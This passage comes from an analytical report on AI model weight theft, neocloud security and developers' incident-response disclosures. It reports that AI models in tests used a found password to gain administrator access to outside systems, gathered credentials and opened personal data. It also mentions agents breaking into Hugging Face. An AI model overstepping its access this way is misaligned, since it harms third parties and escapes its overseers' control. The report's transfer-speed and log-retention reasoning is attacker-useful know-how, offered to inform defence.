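| Anthropic's models | April 2026 | Unknown; by July 30, 2026 | — | Public disclosure on July 30; date of private notice unknown | — |
| Google's May incident | May 2026 | Unknown; by September 2026 | — | Public confirmation in September; date of private notice unknown | — |
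| Medicare portal | June 18, 2026 | August 2026; exact day unknown | — | Government told on September 10 | — |

Only the Ding and Li cases have a detection delay known to the day, 587 days for Ding and 17 for Li, and an average of the two would be meaningless.

*M-Trends 2025* reports that intruders went undetected for a median of 11 days in the cases the security firm Mandiant investigated in 2024. The median was 10 days when the victim found the intrusion itself, 26 days when an outsider told the victim, and 5 days when the attackers announced themselves, usually with a ransom demand.

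Mandiant's 11-day figure mostly describes break-ins by outsiders, so it is not a fair target for detecting theft by an employee. It also includes ransomware attacks, in which the attacker wants the victim to know, whereas someone stealing model weights has no reason to reveal the theft. The 26-day figure may therefore be a better guide, although it too covers only victims who eventually found out.

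### Why the known cases mislead

Mandiant's data and the table include only intrusions that someone discovered. Suppose that intruders get into 100 companies, and 60 find out, with a median delay of 11 days, while the other 40 never do. The median for all 100 is then about the fiftieth shortest delay, which is one of the longest among the 60 known cases and could easily be several months. If more than half of the companies never found out, there would be no median delay, because the middle company would have no delay to measure.

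Any list of recent thefts will also contain too many that companies found quickly, because those that take longer to find come to light later. If someone had begun copying a company's files in March 2025 and the company took as long as Google did to discover it, the company would still not know in early October 2026.

A case also has to become public to appear in the table. Ding's did because Google cooperated with a criminal investigation, Li's because xAI sued him, and the OpenAI forum case only because people talked to a newspaper. Cases that end in a quiet dismissal or a settlement are missing.

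Some of these biases make companies look worse. Prosecutors and journalists choose dramatic cases, so a theft that lasts nineteen months is more likely to become public than an upload that a monitor blocked in two seconds. Google may have stopped many other employees without the public hearing about it. The table therefore cannot be used to estimate how often AI companies catch thieves, but it does show that a company with Google's resources and logs can miss a theft for a year and a half.

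### What silence about stolen weights would mean

The Ding case and the OpenAI forum intrusion involved secrets other than model weights, and xAI's description of its loss is too vague to show whether weights were taken. The more likely a weight theft is to become public, the more the lack of confirmed cases suggests that the weights of closed models (those a company does not publish) are safe.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone steals a particular developer's weights in a given year, and a 20% chance that the public would hear of such a theft within that year. If the year passes without any news, the chance that a theft took place is

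(0.10 × 0.80) ÷ (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90) ≈ 0.08.

After a year with no public report of a theft, the estimated probability that one occurred has fallen only from 10% to about 8%. It would have fallen to about 1% if the public had a 90% chance of hearing of a theft.

The numbers are invented, but the lower chance of publicity seems more realistic for a capable thief. The company would first have to notice the theft, and then it or someone else would have to disclose it. Ding made his theft easier for Google to notice by pitching a startup to investors on the strength of its technology. An intelligence service would not need to attract that kind of attention.

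A lack of news about thefts becomes stronger evidence over time that none happened, because slow investigations finish, employees leave and talk, and a thief may eventually use the model where others can recognise it. The evidence is therefore stronger for 2023 than for this year, when a theft would involve the models a thief would most want.

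## Readiness at neoclouds

Google and xAI could search their own logs to investigate suspected thefts, but a developer that rents computing power may need another company's records. Model weights are mostly stored in data centers, and Thiergart expected developers to stop keeping copies anywhere else. If a neocloud runs the data center, the developer may depend on the neocloud's staff to notice a theft, hand over evidence and cut the connection.

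### Who controls a rented cluster

A developer can rent virtual machines, which share a physical server under a program called a hypervisor, or "bare metal", whole servers on which it installs its own operating system. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026), an article for the chip and data center research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that frontier developers rent bare metal and generally limit the neocloud's operators to read-only access. Control is usually divided roughly as follows:

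| Layer | Who controls it | Records they hold | How they can stop a theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building and hardware | The neocloud or its landlord | Door logs, video, repair records | Remove a person or unplug a machine |
| Network out of the cluster | The neocloud | Amount of traffic and its destinations | Block an address or cut the connection |
| Hypervisor, if there is one | The neocloud | Creation and copying of virtual machines | Suspend a virtual machine |
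| Operating system and jobs | The developer | Logins, file access, running programs | Revoke an account or stop a job |

Providers differ in how much they can see of what runs on their hardware. Lambda (2025) tells customers that it has no logical access to their clusters, so its staff cannot log in to them. Fluidstack advertises in *Security built for high-stakes AI* that its engineers maintain and monitor each cluster directly, with audit logs. Lambda's approach leaves fewer people able to steal a customer's model weights, but Fluidstack's engineers are better placed to notice theft by someone else.

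A third company may also be involved. CoreWeave places some of its equipment in other companies' data centers, and Nebius, a neocloud based in the Netherlands, depends on suppliers for network connectivity. A developer that needs last night's door logs could therefore have to wait for a data center operator with which it has no contract.

The neocloud can always disconnect a cluster, but it may need the customer's permission. The developer can stop its own jobs, but this might not work if an intruder has administrator control of the servers. Both companies therefore need someone on duty who can order a shutdown.

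### Unusual traffic from a rented cluster

Suppose a neocloud's network monitor shows at 2 a.m. that one of a developer's servers has been sending 40 megabytes a second to an unfamiliar address for three hours, or 432 gigabytes in total. The developer's own log for that server records only a 50-gigabyte backup.

| Question | What the neocloud sees | What the developer sees |
|---|---|---|
| How much data left? | 432 gigabytes | A 50-gigabyte backup |
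| What was in it? | Nothing, because the traffic is encrypted | The names of the files in the backup |
| Who sent it? | The server's address | The account and program that made the backup |
| Did the developer approve it? | No information | Approval for the backup |
| Did the neocloud's staff touch the server? | Door records and staff logins | Probably nothing |

Neither company can conclude alone that someone is stealing weights. The neocloud's engineer could reasonably take the traffic for a large backup, and the developer's engineer would see a normal backup and no problem. They discover the problem only by comparing their figures, which leave

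432 − 50 = 382 gigabytes

unexplained. That is more than the 250 gigabytes that a one-terabyte checkpoint takes up after compression. It could still be an innocent transfer that nobody logged, so the developer next has to check which files the server read. An intruder who controls the server can falsify its log, but not the neocloud's traffic count, unless they have broken into the neocloud too.

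Involving a second company can help or hurt detection. Suppose each company independently has a 50% chance of recognising a given theft. Together they will catch 75% of thefts if either can raise the alarm alone, but only 25% if an alarm requires both, as in this example.

Theft by the neocloud's own staff is harder for the developer to detect. A technician who removes a drive or misuses the neocloud's management tools may leave no trace in the developer's logs. The neocloud then has to investigate its own employee and tell a customer what it found. The developer can encrypt stored weights with a key that the neocloud does not have, but the servers must decrypt them to run the model. Some newer chips can shield the decrypted data from the host.

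The companies could agree in advance that the neocloud will block any large transfer to an unlisted address unless the developer approves it within ten minutes. At 40 megabytes a second, the intruder could send another 24 gigabytes in that time, about a tenth of the compressed checkpoint. Blocking the transfer also leaves the server running, so investigators can still examine its memory. But the developer would have to tell the neocloud where it normally sends data, which it may not want to do if the neocloud is also a competitor.

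An assessor can test part of this arrangement without an attack by asking each company separately how much data left a particular server yesterday and where it went. If they need two days to answer, or nobody can explain why their totals differ, they would probably struggle to respond to a real theft.

### What neoclouds disclose

CoreWeave (2026) describes its security program in the annual report it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on March 2, 2026. The program includes documented incident response plans, disaster recovery procedures, cyber insurance and regular penetration tests. CoreWeave retains forensic firms to investigate breaches and help repair the damage. Its security staff monitor for insider threats and handle crisis response. The chief information security officer briefs the full board once a year, with other updates as needed.

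In the report's cybersecurity section, CoreWeave does not mention exercises, name the forensic firms or give detection or response times. It does not discuss theft of customers' model weights or who is allowed to disconnect a customer's cluster. The penetration tests could be long covert campaigns or short scans that its security staff know about. The section therefore provides some evidence that CoreWeave has prepared for a breach, but very little about how well it would respond.

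CoreWeave reports no past incidents that "materially affected our business strategy, results of operations, or financial condition". This is a much narrower claim than having had no breaches. If someone stole a customer's weights, the customer would bear much of the loss, and a theft that nobody noticed would not affect CoreWeave's finances.

The risk summary in Nebius' *Form 20-F* (2025), the company's annual report for 2024, lists cybersecurity, physical security and dependence on third parties as risks to its data centers. Such a warning describes what could go wrong, but not how the company would respond. Nebius has partnered with CrowdStrike to extend protection across its infrastructure, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS, IREN, CRWV At Risk?*. This could improve detection, but such a partnership is not necessarily an incident response retainer.

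Lambda offers customers more detailed documents, including summaries of penetration tests, through an online portal. Customers must sign a confidentiality agreement to see some of them. A developer considering Lambda can therefore learn more than the public can, although a summary may leave out whether Lambda noticed the testers.

### What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 test

Neoclouds often cite SOC 2 and ISO 27001 as evidence of good security. In a SOC 2 report, an independent accounting firm gives its opinion on a service provider's controls. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often several months to a year.

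METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) shows how narrow a SOC 2 assessment can be. METR, which helped investigate the Hugging Face intrusion, described one of its own software platforms and the controls on it. The auditor then assessed whether those controls, as designed on August 1, 2025, would provide reasonable assurance that METR met its commitments. The assessment covered security but not the other four possible categories, which are availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy.

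Lambda has a Type 2 report on security and availability. The security category includes monitoring and incident response, so the auditor may well check that staff reviewed alerts and followed the response plan. But auditors usually check a sample of the incidents a company recorded, and a theft that nobody noticed would not be in the sample.

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A certified company has to identify its risks, choose controls for them, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An outside auditor checks that it does this for the parts of the business the certificate covers. A certified company may have a sound process for reviewing logs and still miss someone copying weights slowly with a valid account. Neither ISO 27001 nor SOC 2 requires anyone to copy a dummy checkpoint out of a cluster and time the response.

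Certificates can also depend on other certificates. Lambda checks the data centers it uses partly by reviewing their SOC 2 reports, and CoreWeave requires its data center and cloud suppliers to comply with both standards. This is sensible, but it doesn't make up for missing detection tests if nobody in the chain has run one.

The number of certificates is not very informative either. Nebius lists six ISO cybersecurity certifications and SOC 2, along with NIS2, DORA and CSA STAR Level 1. NIS2 and DORA are EU laws, and CSA STAR Level 1 is a self-assessment. A developer would learn more from a full SOC 2 Type 2 report, which describes the auditor's tests and any failures. The developer should check that the report covers the service it plans to rent.

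### The ClusterMAX ratings

SemiAnalysis rates neoclouds and larger cloud companies in a system called ClusterMAX, which is based on testing, documents and interviews with customers. In the November 2025 edition, Nanos, Nishball and Shen (2025), in *ClusterMAX™ 2.0*, rated 84 providers on ten criteria, of which security was one. They asked four questions about security:

- whether an outside auditor had confirmed that the provider met basic standards such as SOC 2 or ISO 27001
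- whether it had the more specific certifications that customers around the world need
- whether it kept customers separate on the internal network
- whether its drivers and firmware were up to date, and how it handled new vulnerabilities

None of these questions covers whether the provider would notice a theft or could investigate one. Another criterion, reliability, includes 24-hour support with a response within 15 minutes. This is somewhat relevant because a developer needs to be able to reach someone at the neocloud at night, but the person who answers may only know how to deal with broken chips.

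A highly rated provider can still have poor security. The ratings compare providers with each other, so even the best one could be inadequate for a developer worried about a foreign intelligence service. In the 2025 edition, SemiAnalysis found that a host rated Gold, the second-highest tier, was running outdated software with a known vulnerability. The host also did not belong to the programs through which vendors warn cloud companies about flaws before announcing them. It presumably had a security certificate, since SemiAnalysis gives the lack of one as an example of a critical issue that keeps a provider out of the recommended tiers in *How the ClusterMAX™ Rating System works*.

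SemiAnalysis published its latest ratings in September 2026, in *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026). CoreWeave was the only provider to receive the top rating, Platinum, as in both previous editions. CoreWeave's press release about the result highlighted its reliability, health checks and tools for finding slow chips. These are good reasons to rent from CoreWeave, but health checks look for failing hardware, so they are unlikely to detect a thief, who has no reason to make a chip fail.

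### Flaws in shared systems

For the 2026 ratings, SemiAnalysis tested security in more depth. Between April and July, Nanos and colleagues tested 32 clusters from 25 providers, using publicly known flaws and configuration mistakes. On some shared systems, they could see information about other customers or break out of their software containers. In the worst case, they could combine several weaknesses to run commands in another customer's environment, which they demonstrated on a second account of their own. Customers whose information was exposed included AI labs, banks and a national intelligence agency.

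Some of the flaws would also make a theft harder to investigate. At one provider, a single access key could retrieve monitoring data for every customer. At another, the provider's own key gave administrator access to every machine in the cluster. If a thief used such a key, the activity might look like routine maintenance in the logs. Nanos and colleagues also warn that reinstalling a server may not remove malicious changes to the small computer inside some network cards. A neocloud could therefore give a new customer a server that an intruder had tampered with, thinking it was clean.

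The tests also give a little evidence of how providers respond to problems. One fixed an exposure of customer information within a week, while another needed repeated reminders over a few months. In every case, either the provider confirmed in writing that it had fixed the flaw or the testers verified the fix within 90 days. Only a few of the neoclouds had an automated system for tracking security bulletins, and most of the others updated software monthly or less often. After an earlier round of tests, one provider's marketing team twice asked SemiAnalysis to remove or rephrase a finding.

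But the providers had supplied the clusters for testing, and they responded after Nanos and colleagues had explained the flaw to them. The results therefore do not show whether the providers' staff would have noticed a hostile customer doing the same things.

They may also overstate the risk to frontier developers, because some of the worst flaws involved customers sharing servers. A developer with its own bare-metal servers avoids those flaws, but it may still share the neocloud's network, storage or monitoring systems with other customers, and it still depends on the neocloud's employees.

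### Anthropic's use of SpaceXAI

An AI developer can depend heavily on a host. Anthropic disclosed in its October 2026 prospectus that it had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing capacity from SpaceXAI over terms extending into 2029, the Hindustan Times reported. The capacity will cost about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered all of it, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. SpaceXAI also develops the Grok models, so Anthropic is renting from a competitor.

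The spending figures do not show which models Anthropic runs there or what the contracts require after a breach. But any Claude model that Anthropic trains or serves on this capacity must have its weights on machines in SpaceXAI's data centers. If a SpaceXAI engineer sees strange traffic from those machines, the two companies have to share information quickly, even though they have commercial reasons to be careful about what they tell each other.

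A full shutdown would also be expensive. The capacity costs $3.1 billion a month, or about $4.2 million an hour, so disconnecting all of it for six hours would idle about $25 million worth of computing, before counting any lost revenue. The companies would much rather disconnect only the affected machines, but they can do that safely only if they know which machines the intruder reached. Better logs therefore make containment cheaper, which should make managers less reluctant to order it.

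Anthropic also agreed in April to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036. Using several hosts protects a developer if one fails, but it may mean more copies of the weights and different contacts, logs and contract terms for each host. Many developers can also share a host. CoreWeave says nine of the ten leading model providers are its customers, so an intruder who got deep enough into its systems could threaten several companies' weights.

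### Are neoclouds the weaker link?

Some prominent customers and developers think neoclouds have poor security. Ilya Sutskever, co-founder of OpenAI and of the AI company Safe Superintelligence, wrote in September 2026 that "neoclouds have limited cybersecurity". He worried that rogue AI agents would take over a neocloud to run more copies of themselves. Those agents would need to keep using the machines, so the neocloud would have more time to notice them than to notice a thief who copies the weights and leaves.

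Patrick Wendell, co-founder of the data and AI company Databricks, said in November that he had found only one neocloud with safeguards strong enough to consider for Databricks' customers. He added that some "top" neoclouds lacked a basic understanding of how to separate customers or physically protect a data center, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS And IREN Rally In A ‘Good Day’ For Neoclouds*. Nebius has announced that Databricks chose its cloud for research after a rigorous evaluation. Nebius could be the neocloud Wendell approved of, or Databricks could have lower requirements for its own research than for its customers.

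Companies that host AI work have also been breached recently. In November 2026, Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues listed breaches in *Cybersecurity Monday* at Lightning AI, an AI cloud company, and at Fireworks, which runs models for other businesses. The Fireworks breach affected Cursor, Notion and Uber. The list does not include detection times, so it does not show how quickly such companies notice breaches.

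Hyperscale clouds, the very large cloud businesses of companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, have had security failures too. Intruders used a stolen Microsoft key to read US officials' email in 2023, and Google took 587 days to discover Linwei Ding's first upload. In SemiAnalysis' tests, Microsoft's Azure cloud met the minimum versions for some software but had an out-of-date Nvidia driver. Nanos and colleagues also found very different security results in two Azure environments, which is a reason to assess the particular cluster a developer will use rather than rely on the provider's reputation.

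Neoclouds are probably worse on average than the large clouds at preventing intrusions. Many are young companies that have grown very quickly, and the flaws SemiAnalysis found were often basic. The large clouds' failures are better known partly because governments, courts and journalists have investigated them, so neoclouds' shorter public record of failures is weak evidence that they are safer.

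There is much less evidence about whether a neocloud or a hyperscale cloud would detect a weight theft sooner. Hyperscale companies have larger security teams and more experience with state-sponsored attackers, which should help, but none of the tests described here timed a response to weight theft at either kind of host. A developer that moved its weights from a neocloud to a hyperscale cloud would still depend on another company's network records and need to agree with that company on who can cut the connection outside working hours.

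## What developers disclose about their own readiness

A developer can ask to see a neocloud's audit reports before renting from it, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary. The developer's own customers and the public can rarely ask the same of the developer, so they rely on what it publishes, such as safety frameworks and incident reports, and on what comes out through courts and journalists. In October 2026 Anthropic added a less familiar source when it filed a prospectus, which describes a company to people who might buy its shares.

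### Statements and evidence

The table sorts some of the main public statements about readiness at OpenAI, Google and xAI. A statement counts as having evidence if it includes a time, a date or a log record that someone could check later, even if no outsider has done so. Prosecutors supplied the details about Google, and xAI supplied its own in a lawsuit. The last column covers only what these statements leave out.

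| Subject | Stated | Stated with evidence | Not stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | OpenAI: its current monitor would have given more than a day's warning of the Hugging Face breach | OpenAI: dated alerts from May to July 2026. xAI: a log review found the alleged copying after 17 days | How often OpenAI's monitor raises false alarms |
| Response plans | OpenAI: staff should pause suspicious AI activity within about an hour of an alert | OpenAI: staff began stopping the runs 5 hours 34 minutes after the July 19 alert | OpenAI's target times for network intrusions |
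| Exercises | OpenAI: teams work through a range of scenarios | None | Whether any scenario involved stolen weights |
| Retained firms | OpenAI: CrowdStrike validated key findings | None | The date of the contract; which findings |
| Red-team results | OpenAI: SpecterOps attacks its systems continuously | None | Number of tests; share detected; detection times |
| Log retention | None | Google: logs still showed uploads from 19 months earlier. xAI: logs went back at least 17 days | Anything beyond these minimum periods |

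Nearly all the evidence in the evidence column comes from incidents. OpenAI published its response times after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and the public learned what Google's logs contained through an engineer's trial. The favourable statements, about exercises and simulated attacks, don't include results. A developer with no public incident may therefore have disclosed very little that anyone can check, whether its security is excellent or poor.

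Anthropic's earlier statements have the same weakness. In 2025 it confirmed that it had built an in-house security team and an executive risk council, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*. It had also said it would sweep its offices for hidden surveillance devices. Sweeps are a form of detection, so the obvious evidence would be how often Anthropic does them and whether it has found anything.

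### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on October 26. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company and some existing shareholders were offering 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, or up to about $64 billion. Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, so it generally deserves more trust than a blog post. But the SEC does not vouch for the contents, and Anthropic notes on the cover that no regulator has judged their accuracy.

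The threat of lawsuits also encourages companies to list every danger they can think of. Anthropic's IPO filing devotes about 94 of its 335 pages to risks. Jay Ritter, an expert on public offerings at the University of Florida, noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a long, wide-ranging list of risks.

One test for telling an admission from standard wording is whether the sentence could be false. Any company could truthfully write that hackers might break in. Anthropic warns that states or insiders might access its models and other proprietary data, that someone might take a job there under a false identity, and that outsiders might press employees to share secrets. An assessor could usefully ask how Anthropic would detect each of these, but the warnings don't show whether any of them has already happened.

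Some passages combine a claim about the present with a hypothetical risk. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic as writing that its models produce "a large and growing share of our code". Anthropic adds that misbehaving models could introduce vulnerabilities into its systems. Relying on model-written code affects incident response even if no model misbehaves, because investigators need someone who understands the code an intruder exploited, and fewer people may understand it if a model wrote it.

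Diario Popular's *Anthropic advirtió el peligro de su IA* reports that Anthropic also concedes that its indicators of AI progress may lag, so it might notice a sharp acceleration only afterwards. Such a delay could also affect protection against theft. Under the 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic would add security protections once tests showed that a model had certain dangerous abilities, such as helping a moderately resourced state program develop chemical or biological weapons. If the company recognises those abilities late, there will be a period in which the model's weights are more valuable to a thief than its security was designed to handle.

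Anthropic has made two much more specific disclosures. It said it delayed pre-training a new base model by more than a month to strengthen its safeguards against the theft of weights and intellectual property. (Pre-training is the initial stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of data.) Anthropic also said that four of its models got into outside organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests.

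NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* calls the test incidents previously undisclosed, although Anthropic had announced on July 30 that its models had breached outside organisations. The prospectus seems to describe the same incidents. A mistake in tests run with an outside partner left the environment connected to the internet, despite instructions to disable access. In one case, an early version of a model pursuing an impossible task found a stored password and used it to become an administrator on someone else's system. It also collected more credentials, changed settings and opened an individual's personal data.

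The sessions lasted between 10 and 34 hours. At the worked exercise's rate of 100 megabits per second, an intruder could send 450 gigabytes in ten hours, well over the compressed size of a one-terabyte checkpoint. But Anthropic may have noticed the intrusion weeks after the session ended, so session length can't be used as a measure of detection delay.

By its own account, Anthropic notified everyone affected and found no evidence that the models had coordinated or tried to evade human oversight. Staff could guard against the same cause by trying to reach an outside address from inside a supposedly isolated test environment before the test starts. This check takes a few minutes and doesn't depend on whether a partner followed instructions.

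The filing has also changed since October. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported that by November 3 an amended version included new text on AI safety. The third amendment followed two weeks later. Assessors should compare the security passages in each version, because a change from "could" to "did" would itself be a disclosure.

### Anthropic's security changes

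On August 31, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that, after the test incidents, it had suspended certain cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, in which models learn by trial and error. These steps show that Anthropic will interrupt valuable work over a security problem, but not how fast it can do so, since a decision that managers reach over days is very different from one that an engineer on the night shift has to make in minutes.

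Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a larger set of changes in an essay on November 30. He had moved pre-training of the next frontier model from November to January, partly to "improve the security guarding its model weights", according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. It is unclear whether this is the delay that Anthropic described in October, so the company may have postponed either one or two training runs over the risk of theft.

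A delay of at least six weeks is a substantial competitive sacrifice. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei said only a few months often separate the leading US developers. Six weeks would use up almost half of a three-month lead. The delay is therefore better evidence that Anthropic takes theft seriously than a promise that requires no sacrifice. It also implies that Anthropic's defences fell short of what it wanted for its next model, but it does not show whether the extra weeks will close that gap.

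Amodei said he could extend Anthropic's six-week delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Outsiders could hold Anthropic to this if it named a test in advance, but without one the company can declare itself satisfied whenever it likes. For instance, it might say that training will start only after staff have stopped 29 dummy copies in a row, at speeds and times chosen by someone outside the security team.

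Mathur reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. Alignment work, which tries to make models act as their developers intend, is different from detecting intruders, so an assessor would need to know how many of these people went to security and how many of those now answer alerts at night.

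Amodei also reported that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. He said that AI tools were finding problems on a similar scale across the industry. A company that looks harder will find more, so a high count doesn't necessarily mean weak security. The count doesn't show how many issues remain. If the search found 90% of them, about 2,000 are left, and if it found 99%, fewer than 200 are. It also doesn't show how many of the fixed issues would have helped someone reach the weights.

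When a developer finds a serious flaw, responders should also search the logs for signs that someone exploited it before the fix. Anthropic would provide much better evidence of readiness if it reported how many of the 18,000 issues its staff had checked this way, how far back the logs went, and what the staff found.

Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, and plans to move more research into similar environments. Both changes could make theft easier to detect, because a thief should stand out more there than on a busy research cluster. But this only helps if no copies of the weights remain elsewhere, like the checkpoint OpenAI overlooked in July.

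Anthropic is also replacing some outside software with its own, which Claude is helping to write. This should reduce the risk from a compromised supplier, but it increases Anthropic's reliance on code written by its models, which is the risk it describes to investors. The change may still be worthwhile, because Anthropic can inspect its own code and consult the employees who wrote the instructions for it. Outsiders can't judge that without knowing how carefully staff review the new software.

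### A commitment that depends on hosts

Safety frameworks contain developers' most formal security commitments, and even a fairly precise commitment can be hard to check. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that Anthropic was probably breaking a commitment in its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, apparently in a version that predates the company's 2026 rewrite. Anthropic had committed to withstand corporate espionage teams at the companies that host its model weights. The paper's reasoning is that weights are at most as secure as the company hosting them, and that Anthropic probably could not withstand those teams.

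The first step is a little too strong, because encryption and chips that shield data may protect the weights even from a host. The second step depends on wording that the post describes as slightly ambiguous. A commitment to stop one dishonest technician with access to the machines is much easier to keep than a commitment to stop a team backed by the host's management. The third step is a judgement about probability, and the post reports no test of Anthropic's hosts. Jason Clinton, a deputy chief information security officer at Anthropic, responded with a note.

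The argument over whether Anthropic can stop people at a hosting company from stealing its models has become more important since it agreed to rent enormous computing capacity from SpaceXAI, which builds competing models. Anthropic could do a lot to settle the argument by stating exactly which people at a host it claims to be able to stop. It could then hire testers, give them the same access as those people, and see whether they could take a dummy checkpoint and how long it took anyone to notice.

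### What the outside scores measure

Several outside groups grade AI companies' safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses twelve companies' frameworks for SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. It uses 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gives each company a score, supporting quotations and suggestions on each criterion. Publishing the reasoning is a strength because anyone who disagrees with a score can see the basis for it.

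Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and the Canadian AI company Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. The low scores could partly reflect a demanding standard, since the criteria come from older industries and from a risk management framework whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also co-wrote the study. But Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company matching the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could do much better just by adopting commitments that competitors have already made.

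Security appears under "risk treatment", where the median was 21%. Stelling and colleagues include "containment measures" in this category, meaning controls that prevent a model's theft or escape, not the work of cutting off an intruder. The category also covers safeguards against misuse and evidence that a model is safe, so the 21% is not a score for protecting weights, and even less for responding to a theft. A company could earn marks for filters that stop customers from asking about weapons, even though those filters would not stop a spy from copying the model's files.

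Most of the twelve companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about major decisions like pausing development, and left it unclear who had the final say. This vagueness is a meaningful fault because a framework is supposed to settle such questions before an emergency. A month after the July intrusion, OpenAI staff were still working out who could pause activity. Seven of the companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. The median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was also zero, though Anthropic scored 75%.

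Companies may be vague partly because precise commitments carry legal risk. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, and a promise to act "as appropriate" is hard to violate. Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification, and complained that companies don't always publish a change log. Readers assessing incident response should compare versions of a framework to see whether a deadline or a named role has disappeared.

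The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, publishes a broader assessment called the AI Safety Index. According to Stelling and colleagues, it has 33 indicators across six domains, and many of the indicators concern practices outside the frameworks. A broad index can consider more than one document, but each subject has less influence on the result. If all 33 indicators counted equally, a perfect score on one about security would add only about 3 percentage points to the total, so a developer could get a good overall grade even if it detected incidents very slowly.

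Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their main limitation is that they assess whether a commitment is present rather than how good it is, and that a company may not do what it wrote. Suppose one developer publishes a detailed response plan that nobody has rehearsed, while another publishes nothing but stops 50 of 52 secret test copies in time. The first would score better. The second could overtake it in an afternoon by posting its own plan, without getting any better at stopping a thief.

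The scores are still useful for holding companies to account, because the raters reward promises specific enough that a breach would be clear. The scores may also correlate with performance, because writing a precise plan forces a company to settle who makes each decision. Nobody has shown how strong that correlation is, and testing it would require performance figures that companies don't publish.

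### What secrecy protects

Companies have a good reason to keep their red-team reports and some of this other information private, because attackers could use it. With a list of monitored servers, attackers could work out which ones nobody monitors. If they know that a company deletes its logs after 90 days, they can break in, wait 91 days and then copy the weights, and investigators will no longer be able to see how they got in.

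Summary figures reveal much less, though they aren't completely harmless. Suppose a developer announces that it stops half of its test copies within 20 minutes. A thief with a 250-gigabyte compressed checkpoint could work out that sending it at a little over 200 megabytes a second,

250,000 MB ÷ 1,200 seconds ≈ 208 MB per second,

would give roughly an even chance of finishing in time. That is some help with planning. But the thief would still have to guess whether a faster transfer sets off a faster alarm, and a published time of two minutes might persuade a thief to choose another target. The developer can also avoid most of the problem by publishing the share of copies it stopped before they finished, without giving their speeds.

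| Information | Use to an attacker | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tests, and who ran them | Very little | Everyone |
| Share of test copies stopped in time | Little, unless the share is low | Everyone, after the company has fixed the faults |
| Median and slowest response times | Some help in choosing a speed | Everyone, in broad bands |
| Log retention period | How long to wait before copying | Everyone, as a long minimum; the exact period for assessors |
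| Routes that worked, and gaps in monitoring | A great deal | Assessors only |

OpenAI has already published some information of this kind. An attacker can infer from its two 30-minute targets roughly how long its staff expect to take, and in its August report OpenAI gave the actual times of its failures to the minute. OpenAI evidently thought it could release these figures safely, so it is hard to argue that nobody could safely publish a median from a year of tests.

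A useful disclosure could be two sentences long: "We ran 52 unannounced tests this year, at times chosen by an outside firm. In 49 of them, staff stopped the copying before it finished." The observed failure rate would be 5.8%, with a 95% upper bound of about 14%. Readers would learn more from this than from several pages about a commitment to security, and it would give a thief almost no help getting in.

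Once such figures affect a company's reputation, though, the company has a reason to make the tests easy. It could run them on weekday mornings, or copy the dummy so quickly that nobody could miss it. The outside firm should choose the speeds, accounts and storage systems as well as the times. Before the first test, the company should also commit to publishing the results, because otherwise it could cite security concerns to withhold them in bad years.

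Developers that don't want to publish individual figures could pool them. The Bank of England does something similar when it reports on 13 institutions together without naming the ones that did badly. Pooling would hide less with only five or six frontier developers, and each company could subtract its own results from the total and learn something about its competitors. Pooled figures would still show whether the industry usually stops a copy in time.

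For now, a developer's silence about its results is weak evidence that it performs badly. In theory, silence should reveal more, because the developer with the best record gains by publishing it, the second best then publishes to avoid being mistaken for the rest, and eventually only the worst stay silent. This reasoning fails if readers can't verify the figures, because a developer with poor results could publish equally impressive ones. It also fails if a good developer sincerely believes that any publication would help attackers.

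Asking for confidential disclosure is a better way to find out whether a developer is silent to avoid helping attackers or to avoid embarrassment. Some neoclouds already show customers summaries of penetration tests under confidentiality agreements. A developer could show similar summaries to a government agency or an independent assessor with little risk that attackers would get them. If it refused to disclose even the number of tests and the share it stopped, fear of attackers would probably not be its main reason.

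## Outside inquiries, audits and legal duties

Investigators with access to a company's staff and records can learn things that the company would not have published. The US Cyber Safety Review Board had such access after hackers stole a Microsoft signing key and used it to read US officials' email in 2023. Microsoft used the key, a secret number, to sign tokens, the digital passes that show a user has logged in, so anyone with the key could forge them.

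### The stolen Microsoft key

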